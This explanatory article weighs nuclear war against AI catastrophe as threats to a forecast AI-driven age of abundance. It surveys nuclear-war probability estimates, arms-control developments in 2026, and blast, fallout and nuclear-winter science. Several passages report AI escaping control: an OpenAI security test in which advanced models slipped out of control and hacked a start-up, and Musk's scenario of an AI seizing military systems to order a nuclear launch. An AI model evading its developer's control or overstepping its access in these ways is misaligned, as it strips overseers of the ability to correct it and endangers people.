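# Nuclear war and AI catastrophe as threats to an AI-driven age of abundance

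## What does it mean to say that nuclear war could derail an AI-driven age of abundance?

An age of abundance is a future in which AI and robots make goods and services so plentiful that scarcity and paid work matter little. Science fiction writers have long imagined it, and in the 2020s some of the people who build AI began to predict when it would arrive. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, made one of the boldest forecasts in a July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years. He thought the most likely outcome by 2036 was an "age of amazing abundance", unless an event such as a global thermonuclear war derailed it.

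What people should do depends on whether that exception is the right one. If nuclear war is the main obstacle, arms control and the handling of crises between nuclear powers deserve most of the attention. If AI is more likely to ruin the outcome, hurrying towards abundance may increase the risk. AI could also change the odds of a nuclear war, and a nuclear war could change whether and how people build advanced AI.

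### The forecast and its exception

In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk defined an economy as the production of goods and services. In his account, AI already does much of the thinking but lacks "end effectors", the hands to move things, which humanoid robots would supply. With enough robots and enough AI to direct them, he argued, output would exceed what people could consume, and then nobody would need money. Until then he would have the Treasury send people cheques, and he expects prices to fall because output will grow faster than the money supply. Fortune (2026) reported that people online quickly mocked his prediction about money. Minton Beddoes pointed out that humanoid robots cannot yet do the work, and Musk did not dispute it.

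This is a stronger forecast than one of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The industrial revolution left wages, prices and shortages in place, and transformative AI might do the same. Musk's version needs superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) and the chips, power stations and robot factories to put it to physical use. He named electricity and chips as the present limits on AI, and a large war could destroy both.

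In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of the ten-minute clip that The Economist released, Musk describes the exception as "a massive global thermonuclear war or something like that". An automatic transcript of the full-length recording instead has "a massive global pandemic", followed by a full stop and a stray "war". The stray word and Musk's next sentence, which is about World War III, show that "pandemic" is a transcription error.

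Musk gave nuclear war as an example of "things that could derail this", and did not call it the only threat or the largest. But he then restated the forecast with the absence of a third world war as its one explicit assumption, so a listener could fairly conclude that war was the main worry. His condition had been much looser a year earlier, when he said at a demonstration of his chatbot Grok 4 that a human economy would come to seem quaint, "assuming civilization continues to progress" (Fortune, 2025). That condition covers nearly anything that could go wrong. In the 2026 interview, Minton Beddoes raised the possibility that frightened voters might bring in a government that nationalises or taxes the AI companies until the economy crumbles. Musk conceded "a bumpy road" but kept to his forecast.

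### The weapons and what restrains their use

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, works in two stages. Conventional explosives set off a fission bomb, in which heavy atoms split in a chain reaction. X-rays from that explosion then compress and heat a separate package of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse, which releases far more energy. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 used fission alone and had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. A typical warhead on a long-range missile today has the force of between 100,000 and several hundred thousand tons. The largest bomb ever tested, by the Soviet Union in 1961, had the force of about 50 million tons.

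Nine countries own roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Russia and the United States have a little over 5,000 each, counting retired warheads that await dismantling. China has more than 600 and is adding to them quickly. France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea each have between a few dozen and about 300. Around 4,000 warheads sit on missiles or at bomber bases, and American and Russian crews keep about 2,000 of those ready to launch at short notice. These are outside estimates, because most of these governments publish little. The world total peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

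A "global" thermonuclear war would use the largest of these arsenals, most plausibly America's and Russia's, and perhaps China's. A single nuclear weapon used on a battlefield, or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, could be a historic catastrophe but would not be the event Musk described.

Nuclear powers have tried to avoid such a war mainly through deterrence, preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea provide much of this capability, because an attacker cannot destroy submarines it cannot find. So when Musk assumes there will be no third world war, he implicitly assumes that deterrence will keep working through a decade in which he forecasts that AI will surpass all human intelligence combined.

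### What Musk has said about AI as a danger

In the same interview, Minton Beddoes asked whether humans would still be in control in ten years. Musk thought it unlikely. He said the gap between AI and humans would be much wider than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that it is hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge. She reminded him that on a 2025 podcast with Senator Ted Cruz he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. He replied that the risk was "not zero", that he could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots, and that he had decided to "look on the bright side".

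When she asked directly whether he still held to the 10 to 20%, he talked about the heat death of the universe. When she asked whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds, he said that nobody can stop AI, though people can try to "minimize the probability of the bad outcome". According to the summary above the clip's transcript, he maintained the 10 to 20% figure, but in the clip he neither repeated nor withdrew it. The Economist's *Elon Musk’s vision of the future* quotes him as moving from "exhilaration to terror" about AI within a day, and adds that optimism conveniently serves his interests. According to MyJoyOnline, the recording took place the day before OpenAI revealed that it had lost control of some of its most advanced models in a security test and that they had then hacked a start-up.

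For most of the previous fourteen years, Musk's emphasis had been different. Magzter's *The Control Key* recounts how in 2012 he told Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Two years later Musk warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) connected this warning with Musk's reading of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In 2017 Musk linked the two dangers, writing in posts collected in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause* (Gajanan, 2017) that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war, and that an AI might start the war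 itself if it judged a pre-emptive strike the best path to victory. In 2023 he signed an open letter that asked for a slowdown in AI.

The optimism of July 2026 did not displace these concerns for long. When Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called that September for slower development of the most advanced models, Musk agreed and reposted his own 2014 warning, according to Minval Politika's *Маск забил тревогу из-за ИИ*. Asked around the same time how AI could threaten humanity, he gave the example of an AI that takes over military systems and orders a nuclear launch, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*. In that example, the nuclear strike is itself the AI catastrophe, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two is to blame.

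The only evidence in the July interview that Musk ranks nuclear war above AI is one sentence, and he has more often ranked AI above nuclear war or declined to separate them.

### Delay and permanent loss

Derailing an AI-driven age of abundance can mean delaying it, which people could make up for later, or preventing it permanently. Because Musk's forecast has a date, almost any serious interruption would falsify it, such as a recession, a long chip shortage or a treaty that slows AI down. Very few events could rule out abundance for good, and human extinction is the clearest case. The usual term for such an event is an existential catastrophe, which covers both extinction and a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

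Musk came close to drawing this distinction on 1 December 2026, in the first episode of the podcast *God Coded*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) gives the episode's host, date and publisher (Tablet Studios). A Russian account, Ведомости's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), reports that he listed a natural disaster, a global thermonuclear war and an out-of-control AI as events that could bring civilisation down. An Egyptian account, فيتو's *حرب نووية أو تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), gives more of the passage, in which Musk says that a nuclear war would set humanity back a little, whereas a superintelligence that went wrong might, with a non-zero probability, kill everyone or nearly everyone. Both accounts are translations, so the exact meaning of "a little" is uncertain.

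The phrase is odd for a war with thousands of warheads, but it makes more sense next to his other remark on the podcast, that if people waste the present peak of civilisation, the next one might be thousands of years away. A few thousand years is only a setback on the timescale of a species that hopes to settle other planets. He also proposed archives of human knowledge on the Moon and Mars, to shorten the recovery after a collapse like that of Rome. All of this assumes that civilisation would eventually recover, which could be false. A nuclear war from which it never recovered would count as a permanent loss.

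Permanently preventing abundance could be far worse than delaying it. Suppose that an abundant civilisation would last until a fixed date 10,000 years from now, and that a war would delay its arrival by 100 years. The war would remove 1% of the abundant years, while a permanent loss would remove all of them. The expected loss from each would be equal if the permanent event were one-hundredth as likely as the war. If the fixed date were a million years away, they would be equal if the permanent event were one ten-thousandth as likely.

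Those numbers are invented, and the method is biased. It leaves out the people the war would kill, and it gives a year of plenty in the distant future the same weight as a year of plenty for someone now alive. A person who is fifty in 2036 loses everything Musk promised if it arrives a century late. Someone who cares mainly about people living today will see much less difference between delay and permanent loss than someone who cares about all future generations equally, so the two can agree on every probability and still disagree about the main threat.

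### Why someone might put nuclear war first

People who rank nuclear war as the top threat may have different reasons, and evidence against one reason may not weaken the others.

**AI will go well unless something outside it intervenes.** This reading is the closest to what Musk said in July. He told Minton Beddoes that a truth-seeking and curious AI will foster humanity, and that he thinks AI will probably turn out that way. If he is right, the remaining dangers are external, and a world war is the most obvious. But ranking war above AI as a threat then depends almost entirely on his optimism, for which he offered little beyond intuition. Anyone who thinks AI is substantially more likely than war to end badly by 2036 will reverse the ranking without changing any belief about nuclear weapons. War is also hard to regard as external, since Musk himself has described AI both as a cause of a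 world war and as possibly launching the missiles.

People also disagree about what counts as going well. Loss of control usually means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Musk expects that people will no longer be in charge of events, and hopes that AI will look after them anyway. He recommended Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which vastly superior machine minds run a society of great plenty, as a guide to that future. Minton Beddoes said she did not find it appealing because the humans in it have so little agency. Musk replied that they do have some, "in their small way". Someone who shares her view could see every material promise come true in 2036 and still think that people had suffered a permanent loss.

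**Nuclear weapons exist, while AI doom is conjecture.** Musk has not argued this, but the psychologist Steven Pinker took roughly this position in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which treats nuclear war as a real danger and an AI takeover as a fanciful one. The argument has force because a nuclear war needs no further invention and could begin today, whereas human extinction through AI would require systems more capable than any that now exist. Still, no two nuclear-armed countries have fought a nuclear war, and the only wartime uses, in 1945, were against a country that had no nuclear weapons. Estimates of a global nuclear exchange are therefore extrapolations too. Human extinction through AI is still conjecture, but since OpenAI's incident in July 2026, models slipping out of their developer's control no longer are.

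The larger difficulty is that the age of abundance itself requires superintelligence, or something near it. If superintelligence is unlikely to come soon, so are both the abundance and the worst AI dangers. It is hard to defend being confident about superintelligence when predicting abundance but sceptical about it when assessing the dangers.

**Only a war is large enough to stop a worldwide build-out.** Musk supplied the premises for this argument but did not quite draw the conclusion. He said that he could not stop AI if he wanted to, that an American law against Chinese models would not bind the rest of the world, and that the bottlenecks differ by region, with chips scarce in China and electricity scarce elsewhere. A local shock would therefore move the work to another region. A war among the great powers could wreck chip plants, power grids and data centres on several continents within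 days, and it is hard to think of another event that could.

Deliberate restraint is the obvious alternative to nuclear war as a way to halt the build-out. Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown that would add one or two years, and Musk endorsed it two months after calling the momentum unstoppable. That delay would be short, and its supporters want it. The argument also covers only what could halt construction. An AI catastrophe could leave people dead or powerless before the data centres and robot factories meant to supply them were finished, even if construction stayed on schedule.

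## How likely is a large nuclear war in the next ten to twenty years?

The chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people is roughly 0.5% to 2.5% over the next ten years, and about twice that over twenty, according to the best survey evidence. Nobody can check these figures, because no such war has happened. Well-informed people's estimates also differ by far more than that range suggests.

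### The 2024 survey

The figures come from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of specialists on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran it with Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. They recruited 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on world events. Each expert had at least five years of work related to nuclear policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree.

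In their main question, Williams and colleagues asked participants for the probability that by 2045, a century after Hiroshima, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. They call this a nuclear catastrophe. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires between March and August 2024 and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

The median expert put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. Among 401 members of the US public, who answered a shorter version of the survey, the median was 10%. Estimates varied widely within each group. A quarter of the experts gave 18.5% or more, while another quarter gave 1% or less, no higher than the median superforecaster. The middle half of the superforecasters ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%.

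Participants with high estimates pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of weapons to new countries, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates pointed to the absence of nuclear use since 1945 and to leaders' strong interest in staying alive. Some also argued that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at major cities, which they thought unlikely even if someone used a nuclear weapon.

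Neither group clearly deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within months, which let them learn from their mistakes. The experts know more about the weapons and the governments that own them, but they have no comparable record, and their field may tend to attract people who already think nuclear war is likely.

Newer work has not changed the main estimates. At Harvard in October 2025, Alexander Sorg presented an article based on the survey, and Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) lists the same medians of 5% and 1%. Open Nuclear Network's *Can We Predict the Next Crisis?* summarises a webinar at which a speaker described forecasts that a team produced within 12 hours during the India–Pakistan and Israel–Iran crises. Those forecasts were for handling a crisis as it unfolded and did not replace the long-range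 estimate, which still reflects what people believed in 2024.

### Converting to an annual hazard

A forecast for 2045 does not fit Musk's ten-year horizon and is hard to compare with forecasts over other periods. The usual solution is to convert it to an annual hazard, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not already happened.

Suppose the hazard is the same every year and call it h. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. If P is the probability of at least one catastrophe in n years, then (1 − h)^n = 1 − P, and so

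h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The experts' median estimate of 5% over about 20 years implies a constant risk of about 0.26% a year, since the twentieth root of 0.95 is 0.99744. At that rate, the risk over ten years is 1 − 0.99744^10, or 2.5%. The superforecasters' 1% implies 0.05% a year and 0.5% over ten years. An expert's estimate of 18.5% implies about 1% a year and nearly 10% over ten years.

Dividing by the number of years gives almost the same answer for small probabilities, such as 0.25% a year for a 5% chance over 20 years. For larger probabilities, it understates the annual risk. A 29% chance over 50 years is 0.68% a year, but division gives 0.58%.

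A constant hazard would put the ten-year risk at about 2.5%, but nuclear danger probably comes in bursts, with most of the risk in a few bad weeks. The ten-year risk could be close to 5% if most of the experts' 5% comes from current wars and rivalries, or well under 2.5% if most of it comes from the late 2030s, when China's arsenal may be much larger. Williams and colleagues asked only about the whole period to 2045, so their results don't show how the risk is spread over time.

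### Events that moved the forecasts

Williams and colleagues also asked participants how likely various events were to happen by 2030, and how they would estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2045 if they knew a given event was going to happen. The table gives the medians. "Conflict" means more than 500 deaths in fighting between the two sides within one calendar year.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
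|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Nuclear launch in the mistaken belief of being under attack | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Russia–US conflict | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Conflict between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Non-state group acquires a nuclear weapon | 1% | 2 | 0.3% | 1.8 |
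| China–US conflict | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2 |
| Iran acquires a nuclear weapon | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| India–Pakistan conflict | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |

A war between Russia and NATO would roughly triple the experts' estimate, and an invasion of Taiwan would a little more than double it. Taiwan stands out because the experts also thought an invasion fairly likely. These increases do not measure cause and effect, because a Chinese invasion, besides being dangerous in itself, would show that deterrence had failed in one important place and might be weaker elsewhere.

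Many events that feature in public debate would not change the median participant's estimate, including summits between adversaries, a North Korean nuclear test, an accidental detonation, an American pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and missile submarines becoming easier to detect. About 15% of participants said an accidental detonation would lower their estimate, because it might frighten governments into acting. The submarine result is surprising because second-strike capability depends heavily on keeping submarines hidden.

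The table does not work as a model of the risk. If an invasion of Taiwan has a 25% chance and multiplies the risk by 2.3, then 0.25 × 2.3, or about 58%, of the probability of catastrophe comes from futures in which China has invaded by 2030. Yet when the experts divided the blame for a hypothetical catastrophe among the world's main nuclear rivalries, their median share for China and the United States was only 10% to 15%. Part of the gap may come from wars elsewhere that an invasion would encourage. Another part comes from combining medians from different questions, since only 36 experts' answers went into the multiplier for Taiwan.

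The estimated risk was spread fairly evenly across five rivalries: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the two Koreas and their allies, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Open Nuclear Network's summary of *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* gives Russia and NATO the largest share, 26%.

Only part of this risk is relevant to Musk's exception, since a war between India and Pakistan, for example, could count as a nuclear catastrophe without being a global war. The two rivalries most likely to produce a global war, Russia–NATO and China–US, account for roughly 40% of the total risk. That share implies about a 2% chance by 2045 and 1% over ten years using the expert median, or about 0.2% over ten years using the superforecaster median. These rough figures may be too high, because a war between great powers could kill more than 10 million people and still stop well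 short of using most of the weapons. They could also be too low, since a war in Korea might draw in both China and the United States.

### Older forecasts and the record since 1945

Earlier surveys listed by Williams and colleagues produced higher annual figures, mostly for less extreme events. In 1997 the median estimate among 11 nuclear experts was a 29% chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, or 0.68% a year. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists about a nuclear attack of any kind, and their median estimate was 20% within ten years, or 2.2% a year. A 2015 poll asked 50 national security experts about a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War. Williams and colleagues report its result as 5% over 25 years in their text but as 6.8% by 2030 in their table, or about 0.2% and 0.45% a year. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of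 2022, which asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, produced lower figures than any of these.

The sharp difference between Lugar's 2005 survey and the later ones could mean that the world became safer, but a simpler explanation is that the question changed. A terrorist bomb in one city would have counted in Lugar's survey but would probably not count as a nuclear catastrophe.

More than twenty years have passed without an attack, but this is only weak evidence that Lugar's specialists were too pessimistic. Even if they were right and the risk was 2.2% a year, the chance of 21 years without an attack was 63%.

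The same reasoning applies to the whole period since 1945. The chance of eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe is 96% if the annual hazard is the superforecasters' 0.05%, and 81% if it is the experts' 0.26%. At 1% a year the chance is still 45%, and it falls to 5% only at about 3.7% a year. The record since 1945 is therefore good evidence that nuclear war has not been very likely every year, but it barely helps us choose between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts', since it could reflect either a low risk or a moderate risk and good luck.

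Near misses are inconclusive evidence about the risk of nuclear war, because the more there have been, the harder it is to believe that each came very close to war. People who emphasise luck treat them as wars that nearly happened. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. But if there had been ten such cases, each with a 20% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been only 11%. A long list of close calls without a war is also some evidence that people hold back when the decision is real.

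Neither reading is a safe basis for forecasting, because most of the record comes from a contest between two superpowers, and there are now three large arsenals and six smaller ones.

### How much the numbers can bear

Scouras (2019), of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, wrote in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. The 2024 survey also relied on intuitions, though it collected them more carefully than anyone had before, from people who had spent hours thinking about the question.

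Nuclear forecasters can't learn what "30%" means the way weather forecasters do, by making thousands of predictions and seeing which come true. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that since 1945 there have been only a handful of crises in which the use of nuclear weapons was even remotely plausible. It cites an exercise from March 2022 in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

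In 2024 the Carnegie team held workshops on North Korea, Russia and China to find out whether narrower questions would produce more agreement. The 36 participants included forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on those countries. Each scenario was set in 2029 and began with a crisis in which 25 people had died. Participants estimated the chance of escalation from each threshold to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by America's adversary, nuclear use in the region by the adversary, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also add routes that skipped a threshold.

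They disagreed enormously. The team attributed this mainly to different beliefs about escalation, such as whether an alert would come before or after heavy casualties and whether anyone could control events after the first weapon went off.

Modest differences like these compound over a sequence of steps. If one person gives each of five successive steps a 30% chance and another gives each step 60%, their estimates for the whole sequence are 0.24% and 7.8%, so the second is over thirty times the first.

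The choice of categories can also affect the forecast. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum about forecasts of nuclear war over Ukraine, Peter and Josh questioned the habit of starting from a list of possible outcomes and treating them as about equally likely. With this method, a large nuclear war looks improbable if the list separates containment on one battlefield, in one region, in Ukraine, and in Ukraine with its neighbours, but much more likely if the list is shorter, even though the evidence is the same.

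Wording has a similar effect on the public. Williams and colleagues cite a February 2024 poll in which 67% of American adults called a nuclear war within ten years very or fairly likely. That is hard to reconcile with the median forecast in their own public sample, which put the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 at 10%. Their specialists were inconsistent too, and 50 of the 151 participants gave at least one set of forecasts that contradicted itself or their written reasons.

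These objections weaken any claim to precision, but policymakers use such estimates anyway. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie study cites, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled his troops in Kherson. Fear of that outcome reportedly led to a diplomatic campaign to warn him against it. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), professional forecasters at the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting that year at 0.35%. Both estimates could have been sound, because the first was about the use of a battlefield weapon after a particular defeat, while the second was about all-out war from any cause.

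The survey can reasonably be taken as a guide to the order of magnitude, since even the middle half of the experts' estimates ranges from about 0.5% to 10% over ten years. The record of deterrence is not strong enough to justify an estimate below one in a thousand. If the risk were above one in five, the world would have needed a great deal of luck to avoid a large nuclear war since 1945.

### What has changed by late 2026

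As of early December 2026, none of the wars or detonations in the table is known to have happened, and neither Iran nor any non-state group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon. But several other conditions have worsened since the participants made their forecasts.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The pandemic and then the invasion of Ukraine had already halted the inspections. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries had no treaty, unspoken understanding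 or negotiations on limiting their arsenals, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026). Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a while, but Washington wanted an agreement that included China.

The treaty's expiry date was public in 2024, so the experts could take it into account. They also thought that growth in existing arsenals would raise the risk of catastrophe only a little. Losing the treaty probably matters more for what each side knows about the other than for the number of warheads, since each already had enough to destroy the other as a functioning country.

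Donald Trump announced in late 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear tests, and Russia said it would follow if he did, but neither country is known to have done so yet. Russia and China both deny his accusation that they test in secret. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports fewer than 12 test explosions worldwide in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. The last was North Korea's in 2017. Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban treaty's organisation, warned in Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино»* (2026) that a test by one major power could lead to others.

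Part of the dispute is about what a distant observer can detect. A small nuclear explosion produces a weaker tremor if a country sets it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives that aimed to make tests hidden this way easier to detect.

Fighting has spread more than the treaties' decline alone would suggest. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours with drones and missiles, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The two governments together reported far fewer than 500 dead on their own sides, so the clash fell below the survey's threshold for a conflict. But it showed that two nuclear powers could strike each other's territory and then stop. Russia's war in Ukraine continues,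 and Russian drones have entered the airspace of NATO countries. This brings a war between Russia and NATO, the most dangerous conventional war in the table, closer than it was.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a wider war began on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed an initial agreement under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The conflict continued. In early December an American naval blockade was in place, Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed, and Trump had stopped seeking an agreement, as CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war* reports. Days later he said new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

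Iran has no known nuclear weapon, so the main nuclear danger is that the war persuades its leaders to build one. Okaz's *إيران تتحدى الوكالة الذرية* (2026) reports that UN inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since the war began. The inspectors cannot account for about 441 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026). The Bulletin's experts consider a stockpile of about that size enough for several weapons. The survey's estimate of a 25% chance of an Iranian bomb by 2030 predates these events. The bombing may have destroyed some of Iran's means of building a bomb and strengthened its motive to do so, so it is unclear whether the estimate should now be higher or lower.

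The one diplomatic opening came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no weapons limits or timetable (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism, similar to the measure that the survey's participants thought would reduce the risk most. A summit alone would not have changed the median participant's forecast.

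The best-known measure of the danger is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. On 27 January 2026, nine days before New START expired and a month before the wider war with Iran, the Bulletin moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been. A panel sets the clock by judgement, also weighing climate change, AI and disinformation, and no formula converts the seconds into a probability. In the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), Alexandra Bell, who runs the Bulletin, calls the clock a metaphor and a call to action. The clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis.

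## How much damage would a nuclear war do, and could civilisation recover?

A war that used most of the American and Russian arsenals would probably kill hundreds of millions of people within weeks. If soot from the burning cities reached the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, it could block enough sunlight to cool the planet. This nuclear winter might starve billions more people, many of them in countries that no bomb had hit. Most analysts expect some people to survive even the worst case, but it is much less clear whether they could rebuild an industrial society. That would determine whether the war delayed an age of abundance or prevented it permanently.

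The evidence gets weaker at each step from explosion to famine. Scientists have measured nuclear explosions but not the smoke from a burning modern city, and any prediction of how governments would share food afterwards is a guess.

### Blast, heat and fallout

The flash from a nuclear explosion burns skin and ignites materials kilometres away. The shock wave then flattens buildings and starts more fires in the wreckage, though it can blow out some of the flames. The best measurements of a nuclear explosion's effects on a city come from Japan, where the Hiroshima bomb had killed about 140,000 people by the end of 1945 and the Nagasaki bomb killed 74,000, according to The National's *World in most dangerous nuclear era in decades, UN chief warns* (2026). Later tests showed how heat and pressure weaken with distance, but mostly over open ground or sea. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental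 Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, concluded that existing models oversimplify the physics and need to handle cities and hilly terrain better.

To estimate deaths in a future war, analysts lay these damage zones over a population map. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, considers this part relatively easy. In the abstract of an October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), he says that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions, about ten times as many as fallout would. But analysts have to guess which targets would be hit. In a counterforce strike, which targets the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, each warhead would kill fewer people through blast and fire. Such a strike could also cause more fallout, because destroying buried missile silos takes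 explosions at ground level.

Fallout forms when the fireball touches the ground and sucks up soil and rubble, which mix with radioactive debris and drift back down. The heaviest particles land within a day. Their radiation falls roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is about 1% of its level at one hour. People who can stay indoors for the first days therefore avoid most of the dose. Longer-lived material travels much further. In *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues simulated 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions near the border between Ukraine and Russia. About 40% of the long-lived radioactive material eventually landed in the Southern Hemisphere, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. That figure doesn't measure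 how many people the material would harm.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Smoke in the lower atmosphere rarely lasts more than a few weeks before rain washes it out. Soot in the stratosphere, where there is no rain, can stay for years. The climate effects of a nuclear war therefore depend on both how much smoke there is and how high it rises.

Smoke is most likely to rise that far in a firestorm, in which many fires merge, draw in air from all sides and send it up in a powerful column. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* lists Hamburg and Hiroshima among the cities where firestorms formed in the Second World War, and contrasts them with the Great Chicago Fire, which moved along a front. It also notes that some experts doubted whether American or Soviet cities held enough fuel for a firestorm.

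The National Academies describe a standard way to estimate the soot from a fire:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram of fuel burned

Nuclear winter also depends on the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. All of these factors are uncertain for a modern city. Toon says there are no measurements of smoke from burning buildings.

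Two groups of scientists have reached very different answers. Estimates by Toon and colleagues imply about 2,150 tonnes of soot in the stratosphere for each kiloton of explosive force used on cities. Estimates by Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, imply about 32 tonnes, nearly 70 times less. Because the five quantities are multiplied together, the groups would not need to disagree wildly about any one of them. A factor of 2.3 on each would produce a factor of 64 overall.

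**Fuel load.** Toon's group assumes that fuel rises in proportion to population, with a baseline of 11 tonnes per resident, or 220 kilograms per square metre in a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre. Reisner's group estimated fuel from land use, and modelled a suburban part of Atlanta. The National Academies cite surveys that found an average of only 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre in American cities. They also cite a study of Washington, DC, in which fuel per person ranged from 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes depending on the district, so population is a poor guide to fuel even within one city.

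The population-based method could be least accurate in the crowded cities of South Asia. A survey of homes in Kanpur, India, in the early 1990s found the equivalent of about 30 kilograms of wood per square metre of floor. At that rate, seven-storey buildings would have to cover the whole district, including the streets, to reach 220 kilograms per square metre of ground.

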